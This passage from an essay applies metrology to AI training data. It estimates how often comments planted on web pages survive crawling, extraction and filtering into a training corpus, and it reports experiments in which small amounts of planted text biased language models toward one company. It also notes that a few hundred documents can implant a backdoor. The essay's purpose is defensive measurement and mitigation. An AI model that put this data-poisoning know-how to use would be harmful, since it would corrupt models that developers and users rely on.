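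Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots served by automated networks on 330,567 archived pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a visitor's browser runs the page's code. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a sealed frame that the surrounding page cannot access, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser. The second factor is therefore practically zero, which makes the whole product practically zero however many pages carry advertisements. The result does not cover sponsored articles, which site owners approve and publish as part of the page.

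### A trial budget

Sampling is the easiest source of uncertainty to calculate. If the pages are independent, the standard uncertainty of the first factor is

√(0.034 × 0.966 / 181,857) ≈ 0.0004

This is 0.04 percentage points, or just over 1% of the 3.4%. Pages are not quite independent, because a website usually allows comments on all of its pages or on none. If pages came in groups of ten identical ones, the relative uncertainty would be about 4%.

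The third factor probably has a larger sampling uncertainty than the first. About 6,200 of the sampled pages had comments. If the researchers used all of them in the later tests, roughly 4,400 passed extraction and only about 240 passed the filters, which gives a relative uncertainty of about 6%. Combining the uncertainties of all three factors with the shortcut for products gives a relative uncertainty of 6.4%. The inclusion probability is then 0.13%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points.

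That would be an impressive result if sampling were the main problem. The other entries are much larger or have no known size:

| Source of doubt | Available evidence | Effect on the estimate of 0.13% |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, all three stages | Statistics, on the assumptions above | ± 0.01% |
| Meaning of "open to comments" | A count of pages that accept posts without an account | As low as 0.03% |
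| Choice of test text | Pages with their original comments passed the filters at 7.2% | Up to 0.18% |
| One filtering pipeline | No test of a second pipeline | Unknown, in either direction |
| One public crawl as a proxy for developers' own crawls | None | Unknown, in either direction |
| Simulated placement | Comments on private test sites appeared in the extracted text | Probably lower, because real sites block or delete some comments |
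| Pages that the crawler never visits | None, since every page in the sample came from a crawl | Lower for a comment on an arbitrary page |

JCGM's list of common sources of uncertainty begins with an incomplete definition of the measurand, which is a serious problem here. Graf and colleagues counted any page with comments as open. In a separate breakdown, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%, accepted them without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the first factor would fall from 3.4% to about 0.8%. But an attacker can open accounts, so the right value is probably between the two.

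A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose an analyst judges that the share of open pages lies between 0.8% and 3.4%, and that another developer's filters might keep from a third to three times as much. The filter range is invented for illustration. If all ratios within those ranges are equally likely, the inclusion probability has a 95% interval from about 0.016% to 0.27%, a 17-fold range. Sampling error alone gives an interval from 0.12% to 0.15%. Testing three or four other pipelines would therefore reduce the uncertainty far more than sampling another million pages from the same crawl.

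An uncertainty budget should also account for correlation between its entries. If Common Crawl collects more old blogs than a company's own crawler does, the estimates of the share of pages with comments and the share that pass the filters could both be wrong for that reason. The analyst would then need to include a correlation term, which could make the total uncertainty larger or smaller than if the entries were independent.

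JCGM states that measures of uncertainty do not allow for blunders in recording or analysing data, so someone has to find them by review. The paper's introduction puts the inclusion probability at 0.15%, but its main calculation puts it at 0.13%. The breakdown with 372,883 comment pages comes from half as many archive files as the main sample, which had only about 6,200 comment pages. There may be a simple explanation for both discrepancies, but no uncertainty figure covers them.

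### Which stage a defender should tighten

In the radiance example, most of the benefit came from improving one input. The inclusion probability, by contrast, is the product of three factors, so halving any one of them halves the result. A defender therefore has to choose which factor to reduce based on cost and who controls each stage.

Site owners control the first stage. They can require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post, and moderate comments. Graf and colleagues note that a few software platforms run a large share of the pages with comments, so a change in one platform's settings could close many pages at once. But an AI developer would have to wait for others to make such a change.

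The developer controls filtering, but it already removes more than 94% of the pages and hardly distinguishes planted comments from genuine ones. Pages with planted text passed at 5.5% and pages with their original comments at 7.2%, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. The filters judge a whole page, so a short comment is more likely to pass if the article above it is good. Unless the filters became better at telling the two apart, cutting the remaining planted text by nine-tenths would also remove about nine-tenths of the remaining honest pages with comments.

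Text extraction looks like the best place to start. It lets through 71.9% of the planted text, and a program that recognises comment sections can remove them while leaving the article. If the program removed nine comments in ten, the second factor would fall to about 7% and the inclusion probability to 0.013%. The developer would lose some useful discussion, and the method would not suit forums, where visitors' posts are the main content. A less drastic version would keep the comments but put them through separate, stricter filters.

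Two further defences depend on provenance. A developer could give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or could compare successive snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Comparing snapshots requires the dated, fingerprinted copies that a good level 0 record would contain.

Rewriting the corpus with a language model adds a fourth factor, which depends strongly on what the attacker planted. Graf and colleagues rewrote 257 to 310 poisoned documents of each of four kinds. Deliberate gibberish survived in about 1% of the documents that contained it, the trigger phrase for a backdoor in 6.7%, and plain claims that one company's product was better than another's in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore be a fairly good defence against crude triggers but a poor one against false statements in ordinary prose, such as the claim about the bay.

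### What the inclusion estimate can support

Comparisons are more reliable than the absolute figure. If a developer measures the inclusion probability before and after changing the extraction program, using the same crawl and filters, many of the unknown errors affect both measurements in the same proportion and cancel in the ratio. A finding that the new program lets through a tenth as much as the old one could be trustworthy even if neither probability were accurate to within a factor of three. The contrast between comments and advertisements is similarly robust because it depends on a difference in how web pages load.

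The chance that a particular corpus contains poison depends on how many attempts people make as well as on this estimate. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, 100,000 independent attempts on randomly chosen pages from the crawl would add about 130 poisoned documents. Nobody has good statistics on attempts. An analyst could enter a Type B judgement of their number, but its uncertainty would dominate the budget, and an attacker who read the budget could choose another route.

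*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real placement. It traced the output of tools that some website operators use to feed AI crawlers meaningless or false text. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three sources of this kind, and one page had reached FineWeb. This confirms that deliberately placed text can get into a released training corpus. These counts don't give the probability that a comment would be included, because the operators controlled whole pages and FineWeb may not draw on all the crawls that held the 564 documents.

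Developers could get a better figure by placing harmless, recognisable text in the comment sections of websites they own and counting how much of it reaches their corpus. This would replace the simulated placement with a real one and test their own crawler and filters, though their sites might not be typical of the web.

### Inclusion and effect are separate quantities

Graf and colleagues also tested how planted text in the training data affects a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, and added a small proportion of text that favoured one company over a competitor. The three pairs of competitors were two car makers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean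 data did so 52–55% of the time.

The researchers tested each model again after fine-tuning it on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The table gives the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size for the smallest and largest proportions of planted text.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.1% planted, after |
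|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

All the models had learned the preference before fine-tuning. In the largest model, a hundred times as much planted text raised the effect only from 11.2 to 19.0 points. A defender who cut the inclusion probability by 99% might therefore remove less than half of the effect. No single sensitivity coefficient can convert inclusion probability into the size of the effect.

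At the lowest proportion of planted text, the effect grew with the size of the model. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw roughly 520,000 planted tokens and the smallest 26,000. The number of planted examples may matter more than their share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues cite evidence that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

Fine-tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. With 0.1% planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. Fine-tuning did not change the inclusion probability. The remaining differences are too small to interpret with confidence, because the researchers used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies and gave no uncertainties. In the largest model, for example, the shift after fine-tuning was 3.3 points with 0.01% planted text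 but 2.6 with 0.1%.

The study's inclusion probability is also based on documents, while its training experiments use tokens. A 37.5-word comment is a twentieth of the text on a 750-word page, so the planted share of tokens would be a twentieth of the planted share of documents. Estimating harm from inclusion requires this conversion and a second budget, whose measurand is a change in the model's behaviour. That budget would need separate entries for each kind of behaviour, since a mild preference for one car maker that fades during fine-tuning is poor evidence of how long a backdoor would last.

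## What is being measured in sensor data, labels and web text

The trial budget for web comments worked because it had a measurand, the inclusion probability. But that probability concerns how text gets into a corpus, and gives no information about the text itself. A sceptical metrologist could therefore object to the whole idea of traceable training text:

1. A result has metrological traceability only if it has a measurand and a reference.
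2. Web text has neither.
3. So web text cannot have metrological traceability.

The argument is valid, and its first premise follows from the official definition. The second premise is weaker, because a steel rod has no measurand either until someone decides to measure its length, mass or hardness. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the official vocabulary, concludes that analysts must think clearly about what they are going to measure and say what it is when they publish. A developer would likewise have to choose a property of the data, define it and find something to compare it with. How far they can do this depends on the kind of data.

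### Sensor data

The objection is weakest for instrument readings. Each pixel in a calibrated satellite image has a radiance, with a unit and a chain of calibrations. A developer who trains a model on such images can keep the uncertainties with the data.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Observation Foundation Models for Terrestrial Ecohydrology*, review large models trained on archives of satellite data and then adapted to particular tasks. They sort what people infer from such data into four tiers by distance from the original measurement. The table follows one of their examples, the faint fluorescence that plants give off during photosynthesis.

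| Tier | Example | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0: calibrated signals | Light from a forest canopy, including some fluorescence | Errors in calibration and in allowing for the atmosphere |
| 1: retrievals and indices | The fluorescence alone | Errors in separating it from reflected sunlight |
| 2: estimated states and fluxes | The carbon that the forest takes up | Weather data and a model of photosynthesis |
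| 3: mechanisms, events and decisions | A finding that drought is stressing the trees | An interpretation of several variables over time |

The chain of calibrations applies directly at tier 0, but good references become scarce at higher tiers. For example, towers above a forest measure the net exchange of carbon dioxide, so scientists need a further model to separate what the trees take up from what the forest releases. Many developers avoid the problem by testing their model against an existing map. Yu and colleagues note that agreement with a map shows only that the model can reproduce that map, including its mistakes.

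They propose that each future study include an "inference contract" and an uncertainty budget that runs from the observation to the model's output. The contract would state the physical quantity and its unit, the processing level, the area and period covered, the reference and how independent it is, the assumptions, and the intended interpretation. The budget would list separately the errors from measurement, labels, sampling and the model, and the effect of using the model in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers would also say in advance what result would prove them wrong. If they claimed that a model could estimate carbon uptake, for example, they might test it at sites and in seasons excluded from training.

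A learned model makes such a budget harder to draw up. AlphaEarth Foundations, one of the models in the review, condenses data from many sensors into 64 numbers for each place and period. These numbers have no units, so an analyst can state a physical uncertainty only for quantities that a later model calculates from them. A learned model's sensitivity coefficients can also be unreliable. Yu and colleagues cite tests in which learned models predicted acceptably well but responded to small changes in their inputs in physically implausible ways. An analyst who used coefficients from such a model would get the wrong uncertainty even for an acceptable prediction.

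Current practice falls far short of the proposal. Yu and colleagues scored 20 comparative studies on their coverage of eight aspects of evaluation. For uncertainty and reliability, the average was 5% of the maximum score in general benchmarks and 15% in studies of water, energy and carbon. They also cite a survey of 89 geospatial models, of which 63 were accessible and none of those had documented uncertainty estimates. This kind of data has a measurand and a reference, but developers rarely propagate the uncertainty.

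### Labels and the uncertainty of a category

A model that learns to map forests also needs examples that somebody has labelled "forest". A land-cover class is a nominal property, which has categories but no magnitude, and under the current international vocabulary measurement does not apply to such properties. Assigning a category is called an examination. *Vocabulary on nominal property, examination, and related concepts for clinical laboratory sciences* (Nordin, Dybkaer and colleagues, 2018) defines examination as the counterpart of measurement, in which the property is compared with a reference of a similar kind. Under this definition, the reference can be a certified material or merely a person's memory of a colour, so an annotator who judges a comment by a private sense of rudeness is carrying out an examination, though with a poor reference.

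The standard guides do not explain how to calculate the uncertainty of a category. Standard uncertainty is a standard deviation, which depends on the distances between values, and categories such as forest and grassland have no distance between them. The one exception in the GUM documents is deciding whether a product meets a specification, such as a limit on mercury in water, where the category comes from comparing a measured number with a fixed threshold.

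Laboratories often report a category without stating any uncertainty. In *Foundations of uncertainty in evaluation of nominal properties*, Mari, Narduzzi and colleagues object that reporting only "blood group A" gives the misleading impression that the result is certain. They also point out that examinations have no equivalent of the SI. Two results are comparable only if they use the same classification system. For example, the same mark can be a Latin P or a Greek rho depending on the alphabet. Similarly, one land-cover map may have a single class for tree cover while another separates broad-leaved from coniferous forest.

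The draft fourth edition of the vocabulary would fill part of the gap with a chapter of 20 entries on nominal properties, including examination uncertainty and examination calibration. One reviewer wanted to delete the chapter and count categories as quantities, but JCGM's working group replied that this would contradict "a century-long tradition". A dispute over how to define measurement uncertainty delayed the entry on examination uncertainty. According to the minutes of JCGM's January 2026 meeting, some members wanted to define measurement uncertainty as the doubt about a value that remains after measurement. Of the roughly 450 people who gave their views at a webinar, two-thirds supported the change, but half wanted more justification, and the drafters kept the old definition.

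Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, offer a practical solution, which is to report a probability for every class. For a number, a probability distribution contains everything known about the uncertainty, and the standard deviation merely summarises it. A list of class probabilities does the same job for a category. One common summary is entropy, scaled to run from 0 for certainty to 1 when all K classes are equally likely:

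H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

Suppose there are six classes, and two pixels each have a 50% probability of being forest. For the first pixel, the other five classes have 10% each. For the second, grassland has 46% and the remaining four have 1% each. A user who sees only "forest, 50%" cannot tell the pixels apart, but the entropy is 0.84 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

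Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on the whole list, because later calculations need it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a pixel is forest with probability 0.7 and grassland with probability 0.3. Forest stores 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare with a standard uncertainty of 10, and grassland stores 20 with a standard uncertainty of 5. The expected amount is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 tonnes per hectare

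and its variance is

0.7 × (10² + 100²) + 0.3 × (5² + 20²) − 76² ≈ 1,420

which gives a standard uncertainty of about 38 tonnes. Somebody who had kept only the label "forest" would have reported 100 ± 10. Most of the uncertainty comes from doubt about the category, and dropping the probabilities hides it completely.

### Two tests of the framework

Bilson and colleagues tried this first on a 20-kilometre square of Scotland, using images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. They took their labels from existing land-cover maps and kept only pixels that had stayed in one class for three years and that the earlier mapping program had classified with more than 95% confidence. That left 189,142 pixels of forest, cropland, grassland or settlements, or 4.7% of the area. The satellite readings are uncertain mainly because nobody knows exactly how much haze was in the air, so they generated 25 versions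 of each reading with different amounts of haze.

They trained a model on a tenth of the pixels from June 2020 and tested it on the rest. It disagreed with the labels for 1.2% of pixels in 2020 and 5.7% in June 2021. The score for its probabilities rose from 0.08 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting from how common each class is.

The satellite readings in this test are traceable, but the labels are much less so. They are the output of an earlier classifier, restricted to the places where it was most confident. The 1.2% therefore measures disagreement with an older map on some of the easiest land in the square. A surveyor who visited a random sample of all the pixels might find a much higher error rate. The method also describes the uncertainty of the readings in detail but treats each label as correct. If the older map had systematically confused two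 classes, the new model would repeat the error with high confidence.

The second case was atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Wearable devices can look for it by shining light into the skin and recording changes in blood volume. The dataset had more than 100,000 recordings, each 25 seconds long, from 134 patients. The researchers trained a neural network on data from 110 of the patients and tested it on data from the other 24. It misclassified 20.9% of the recordings. Its probabilities scored 0.87 on the same 0-to-1 scale, which made them only slightly more informative than the overall frequency of the condition. Class probabilities express uncertainty, but developers still have to check how good they are.

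Heart rhythm labels are easier to check than land cover labels taken from an old map. Doctors usually diagnose atrial fibrillation from an electrocardiogram, an electrical recording of the heart, so a laboratory that doubts a label can compare it with an accepted procedure. ISO 33406 covers reference materials whose properties are categories like this one. Under the standard, as Bilson and colleagues describe it, a producer should follow the ordinary rules of traceability when a category depends on a measured quantity, such as a melting point, and should name the reference when the category depends on comparison with one. Developers could do the same for training labels with little extra work.

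### When annotators disagree

Developers usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise and remove it by majority vote. Metrologists would consider another explanation, definitional uncertainty. The standard definition, given by NPL India, is the part of the uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". The length of a steel rod has a little of it, because the ends are slightly rough and length isn't defined precisely enough to determine which bump to measure from. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) treats it as the minimum uncertainty, which a better instrument cannot reduce. The GUM assumes that this minimum is negligible, which is reasonable for the length of a rod but unlikely to hold for the rudeness of a comment.

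Repeating the labelling can help separate the two explanations. Suppose two annotators label the same comments twice, a month apart. Each repeats their own label 97% of the time, but they agree with each other only 80% of the time. Random slips would reduce both figures about equally, so most of the disagreement must come from stable differences between the annotators. One of them may have misread the instructions, which a supervisor can correct. But if both can justify their labels from the instructions, they are judging different properties that are both called "rude", and adding a third annotator to break ties would not settle what the word means.

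The developer could narrow the definition, for example to "contains an insult aimed at a named person", or change the measurand to the share of adults in a given country who would call the comment rude. The second option makes disagreement part of the result. If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen adults call the comment rude, the estimate is 60% with a standard uncertainty of about 5 percentage points, and a second laboratory that repeats the survey should get a similar figure. But a developer who wants to protect a minority from insults that most people don't notice would need a different measurand, and developers can't use metrology to decide which measurand to choose.

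### Five properties of a web page

For each property of a text that we might measure, we can ask whether two competent laboratories would agree on the answer and what they would compare the text with. The page claiming that the bay is safe for swimming all year is a good test case.

The easiest property to define is the sequence of bytes the publisher's server sent. Two laboratories with the same stored file will get the same hash, and they can compare it with the one the crawler computed at download. The definition must also specify the crawler and the moment of download, because a server may send different versions of a page to different countries or devices. Nobody can repeat last year's download, so the original record is the only reference.

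Authorship is harder to define. The tourist office may have published the page, a freelance writer may have drafted it with a language model, and an editor may have changed half the words. A laboratory could name any of them as the author, depending on the definition. A digital signature is a good reference for who vouched for the page, and laboratories will agree on the answer. To identify who composed the sentences, they can only compare the style with other writing by the same person, so they should report probabilities. Two competent laboratories could easily report different probabilities for a page of a few hundred words.

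Whether laboratories can measure the truth of the page depends on the kind of statement it makes. If it gave the water temperature at the pier at noon on 3 May, two laboratories could compare the figure with a calibrated thermometer's record. "Safe for swimming" has no measurand until somebody specifies one, perhaps a maximum speed for the current and a maximum count of bacteria. Laboratories could then measure both all year and would probably reach the same verdict. But these are properties of the bay, so somebody would have to take measurements there. Checking billions of pages this way would be too expensive, and many contain opinions, fiction or predictions that no instrument can check. A cheaper measurand is the share of a corpus's checkable statements that contradict a named edition of an encyclopedia. Laboratories could agree on that fairly well, although it only measures consistency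 with the encyclopedia, where people can also plant false statements.

Harmlessness matters most for poisoning and is the least well defined of the five. A page about pesticides may be useful to a farmer but dangerous to someone else. Harm to a model is even harder to define because it does not depend on the page alone. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, the same share of planted text changed a model's preferences by different amounts depending on the model's size and later fine-tuning. Two laboratories would agree only if they followed the same procedure, such as training a specified model with and without a given set of pages and then applying a specified test. The result would be a difference between two models that applied only to that set of pages in that mixture, and repeating the procedure for every page would be too expensive.

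Representativeness is a property of a whole corpus rather than a single page, and it has no meaning until the developer says what the corpus should represent. "Human knowledge" is too vague to sample from. If the developer instead chooses all the English pages in one dated crawl, laboratories can draw random samples from both the crawl and the corpus, sort the pages by topic, and compare each topic's share. The laboratories' results will agree within sampling error if they use the same list of topics and the same instructions for assigning them. Because the crawl is the reference, this comparison can't show what the crawl itself is missing.

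The objection's second premise is therefore false as stated, because text does have properties with a clear definition and a usable reference. A narrower objection still holds. The best-defined property, the bytes, has little to do with whether a page is poisoned, and the property a defender most wants to know about has no accepted definition or reference.

### References outside the SI

Metrologists have dealt with properties that lack a suitable unit. Under JCGM's definitions of both quantity and traceability, a procedure or a material can take the place of a unit.

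The hardness of steel depends on a procedure. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal under fixed loads, and the operator converts the depth h to a number:

hardness = 100 − h / 0.002 mm

A dent 0.08 mm deep gives a hardness of 60. A cone of another shape would give another number, and neither number would be more correct. Engineers accept this because every laboratory can follow the same procedure and the result helps predict how a tool will wear.

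Medicine often uses a material as its reference instead. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines International Units for substances such as clotting factors, whose biological effect matters more than their mass. It keeps a stock of a reference preparation, assigns a number of units to each ampoule, and lets laboratories compare their samples with it. When the stock runs low, several laboratories compare a new batch with the old one so that the unit stays the same.

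Geochemists likewise report the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 in a sample relative to the ratio in an agreed standard:

δ = (ratio in sample / ratio in standard) − 1

The standard was originally a fossil from South Carolina. The supply ran out long ago, and laboratories now use other carbonates with agreed values. Geochemists had to stop using one of these, a lithium carbonate, as a carbon standard because it was absorbing carbon dioxide from the air, which slowly changed its value. Gas analysis has a similar history. According to BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, the Director of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures told its governing committee that gas laboratories had long based their scales on physical standards with no link to the SI.

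Subjective judgements can also count as measurements. The vocabulary gives a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five as an example of an ordinal quantity, one that people can rank but not add or subtract, and ISO/IEC's draft keeps ordinal properties within measurement. A rating of rudeness from zero to five could also qualify if there were a fixed procedure for obtaining it.

So a measurement can be metrologically traceable without an SI unit. In each of the precedents, laboratories agreed on one procedure or material, kept checking that it was stable, and had a practical reason to care about the number. Text would need the same, and the last condition may be the hardest to meet. An industry could agree on a score for the quality of web pages and trace every result to it, but the traceability would be of little use unless the score predicted something about the models trained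 on those pages.

### Whether a reference corpus would behave like real text

A reference corpus would be a fixed set of documents with certified properties, which developers could use to check their extraction programs and filters. In its official terminology for chemists, IUPAC calls the equivalent for categories an *examination standard*. Its example is typical bacteria of a species, which a laboratory compares with an unknown sample. A corpus could similarly include typical advertisements, typical machine-written pages, and articles with planted comments in known positions.

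Medical laboratories learned that a reference material also has to be commutable, meaning it behaves like real samples. JCTLM, an international committee on traceability in laboratory medicine, takes its formal definition of commutability from the vocabulary. Under that definition, the relation between the results of two measuring procedures should be the same for the reference material as for the samples that laboratories normally test.

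Suppose method B reads 10% higher than method A on fresh blood from patients. A producer freeze-dries some blood to make a reference material with a certified value of 100. If the material is commutable, method A might read 100 on it and method B 110. The laboratory using method B then corrects its readings, and the two methods agree on patients' blood. But freeze-drying can change the blood so that both methods read 100. In that case neither laboratory makes a correction, and their results for the same patient still differ by 10%, even though both have documents showing successful calibration.

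The same could easily happen with text. Suppose filter X wrongly accepts 10% of the unsuitable pages in a fresh crawl and filter Y accepts 20%, but both accept only 2% of those in the reference corpus because the examples there are obvious. A developer who relied on the corpus would conclude that both filters were excellent and equally good. To test for this, the certifier could run several filters on the reference documents and on a hand-checked random sample of newly crawled pages. If the filters' relative performance differs between the two sets, the corpus is not commutable for that purpose, though it might still be suitable for another, such as checking that extraction programs keep the main text.

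Unlike freeze-dried blood, reference documents will end up in training data once they are public, including the data for the small models that developers use as filters. A filter may then do well on them because it has seen them before, so the documents, though unchanged, would no longer show how it handles new pages. The web changes as well, and a corpus from before the spread of machine-written text would be a poor guide to a crawl from 2026. The certifier would therefore have to keep some documents secret, replace them regularly, and put an expiry date on each issue. It would also have to compare each new issue with the old one, as WHO does with its batches.

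The size of such a corpus is manageable. To measure an error rate of about 1% with a standard uncertainty of a tenth of that, a certifier needs roughly

0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² = 9,900 documents

for each kind of page. Several people would have to examine each document independently, so the cost would be mainly in labour.

Since 1992, NIST has built test collections for search engines, in which assessors judge which documents are relevant to each query. NIST researchers found that assessors often disagreed about individual documents, but substituting one assessor's judgements for another's made little difference to which search engines performed best. A reference corpus might therefore rank filters reliably even if its labels were too uncertain to establish any filter's true error rate.

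### Who could certify it

A certified reference material comes with documents from an authoritative body that state its property values, with their uncertainties and traceability. No body has that authority for text. National metrology institutes know how to assign values and run comparisons between laboratories, but most have little experience of judging web pages. AI developers have that experience, but they also have a strong interest in the result.

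The Bureau's Director has listed reasons for running a comparison from one place, and several apply to a reference corpus. The corpus needs a single stable reference, it is expensive to develop, and laboratories have to reach a consensus before they can use it. The Director also argued that a central body can guarantee access for all member states whatever the political climate. However, some countries prefer to keep their own scales for independence, which also avoids a single point of failure. The Bureau is unlikely to host the corpus in the near future. In early 2026 it was planning for budget increases below inflation, and its Director described its capacity for wider digital services as limited.

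WHO's arrangement seems the better one to follow, because laboratories in several countries study a proposed material and a separate expert committee decides whether to adopt it and what value to assign. For text, libraries or web archives could supply the pages, institutes in different countries could organise independent examinations, and developers could pay without having a vote. The committee would have to certify one property at a time. It could certify the position of a planted comment or the language of a page almost immediately, because examiners would know the answer or agree on it. Before certifying text as harmless, the committee would have to choose a model, a training mixture and a test, and developers who use different ones would have good reason to doubt that the certificate applied to them.

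## Finding poisoned data by comparison and sampling

An uncertainty budget cannot include an error that nobody has thought of. Metrologists look for such errors by repeating a measurement at another time, with another instrument or in another laboratory, and investigating when the results differ by more than they should. AI developers can apply the same idea to training data without waiting for a certified reference corpus. But poisoned documents may be so rare that checks which work well in a laboratory find none of them.

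### Check standards and control charts

To detect drift, a laboratory repeatedly measures a stable object called a check standard. According to NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?*, it should be the same type of object the laboratory usually measures, and staff can pick one at random from their regular work. They plot each result on a control chart, which has a line at the long-run average and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. If nothing has changed, a result falls outside those limits about once in 370 measurements, so staff investigate any result that does.

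The simplest version, the Shewhart chart, judges each result separately and is slow to reveal small changes. If the system shifts by one standard deviation, each new result has only about a 2% chance of crossing the limit, and the laboratory will make 44 measurements on average before one does. A moving average is quicker:

new average = 0.2 × latest result + 0.8 × previous average

This average varies a third as much as single results, so its limits can be a third as wide, and it reveals the same shift after about 11 measurements. NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability* shows both charts for a kilogram check standard whose readings shifted slightly after 1985. Only a few single readings crossed the Shewhart limits, but the moving average crossed its limits repeatedly.

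A chart alone cannot show whether a lasting shift came from a change in the laboratory's reference, damage to the check standard, or a change in the staff's procedure. It also cannot reveal an error that was there from the start. For a full check on bias, NIST's *SOP 17* (2019) recommends getting the check standard's reference value from an outside accredited laboratory.

An AI developer can run a fixed set of pages through the pipeline after every software update. Most software gives the same output for the same input, so even one unexpected difference is worth investigating. Control charts are more useful for quantities that vary, such as the share of each month's crawl that a filter rejects. If that share is normally 60%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a month at 62% is worth investigating too. The cause might be a fault in the filter or a sudden increase in machine-written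 pages. But 250 poisoned pages among a billion would change the share by at most 0.000025 percentage points, which is too small to see on a control chart.

### Comparisons between laboratories

Comparison exercises, which assessors already use when accrediting laboratories, can reveal errors that were there from the start. The organiser usually judges each result by its E_n score, which Yi, Kim and colleagues, in *Formulation of a New En Score in the Proficiency Test*, give as

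E_n = (x − y) / √(U_x² + U_y²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, y is the reference value, and U_x and U_y are their expanded uncertainties. A score between −1 and +1 is a pass.

Suppose the reference temperature of a water bath is 20.00 °C, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.04 °C, and a laboratory reports 20.16 ± 0.10 °C. Its score is 0.16 / √(0.10² + 0.04²) ≈ 1.5, so the laboratory fails. Either it left an error out of its uncertainty budget or it underestimated an error that it knew about.

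The laboratory could have passed with the same reading by claiming an uncertainty of 0.30 °C, which gives a score of 0.53. Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, found a related problem in comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure. An unstable travelling standard or fluctuating laboratory readings add uncertainty to the score's denominator, which makes it easier to pass. They prefer criteria that allow a verdict of "inconclusive", which some earlier passes would have received.

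The formula also applies only if the two results have unrelated errors. If the institute that supplied the reference value also calibrated the laboratory's thermometer, some errors affect both results equally and cancel in the difference. The results should then agree more closely than the formula allows for, so the ordinary score understates any disagreement, as Yi and colleagues point out. With a correlation coefficient r, the denominator becomes √(U_x² + U_y² − 2rU_xU_y). In the water bath example, a difference of 0.10 °C scores 0.93 if the errors are unrelated, but 1.15 if r is 0.5.

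Satellite operators can compare readings from two satellites that view the same place at nearly the same time and from similar angles. Any difference between the readings then comes mostly from the instruments. An international programme uses such comparisons to correct weather satellites, but it assumes that its reference instrument's readings are correct. *Extending the Global Space-Based Inter-Calibration System (GSICS) to Tie Satellite Radiances* (2020) states that the programme's products assign no uncertainty to the reference's calibration.

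Two instruments of the same design can agree more closely with each other than with an outside instrument. Alinejad, Penne and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit Intra-calibration of a Hyperspectral Satellite Constellation*, studied two small Norwegian satellites with identically designed instruments. With their laboratory calibrations, the satellites differed from NASA's PACE satellite by 7.1% and 17.3% over a site in the Libyan desert. Recalibration in orbit reduced the average difference to 4.0%. The shapes of the two satellites' spectra then differed by 1.3% from each other but by about 3% from PACE's.

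### A common error in measurements of the Sun

Total solar irradiance is the power of sunlight reaching one square metre facing the Sun, above the atmosphere and at the Earth's average distance. Scientists in the 1990s put it at 1365.4 ± 1.3 watts per square metre, and the instruments in orbit all gave readings near 1365. In 2003 NASA launched a new instrument, the Total Irradiance Monitor (TIM), whose readings were about 0.35% lower. Kopp recalls in *Greg Kopp's TSI Page* that other researchers at first dismissed the difference as an error in TIM.

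*A new, lower value of total solar irradiance* (Kopp and Lean, 2011) gave 1360.8 ± 0.5 watts per square metre as the best value for the quiet Sun of 2008, 4.6 watts below the earlier value of 1365.4 ± 1.3. The stated uncertainties are too small to explain the gap. Even if both are standard uncertainties and are doubled, the E_n score is 4.6 / √(2.6² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.7, above the usual limit of 1 for agreement.

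The older instruments had a wide opening at the front and, behind it, the small aperture that defined the beam. This design let in two to three times as much light as they were meant to measure, and some of the excess scattered into the detector. TIM had the small aperture at the front. The older instruments' agreement was weak evidence that they were right, because their shared design made them all read too high.

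The comparison showed that something was wrong but not which instrument was at fault, and a majority vote would have rejected TIM's reading. Researchers then built a facility to test instruments in a vacuum against a very cold detector that NIST had calibrated. A ground copy of TIM read 0.037% low, close to the test's uncertainty of 0.032%. A ground unit of VIRGO, one of the older designs, read 0.90% high when the beam overfilled its front opening. Scattered light accounted for 0.15 percentage points of this, and a poorly understood error in measuring optical power for 0.73. Scattering did not explain every instrument's error equally well, but Kopp and Lean concluded that scattering and diffraction probably caused most of the disagreement in orbit. Three later satellite instruments have confirmed the lower value.

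The Sun had not dimmed, but the correction mattered for climate science. It was equivalent to a change of 0.8 watts per square metre in the energy heating the Earth, almost as large as the planet's estimated energy imbalance of 0.85.

### Dark uncertainty

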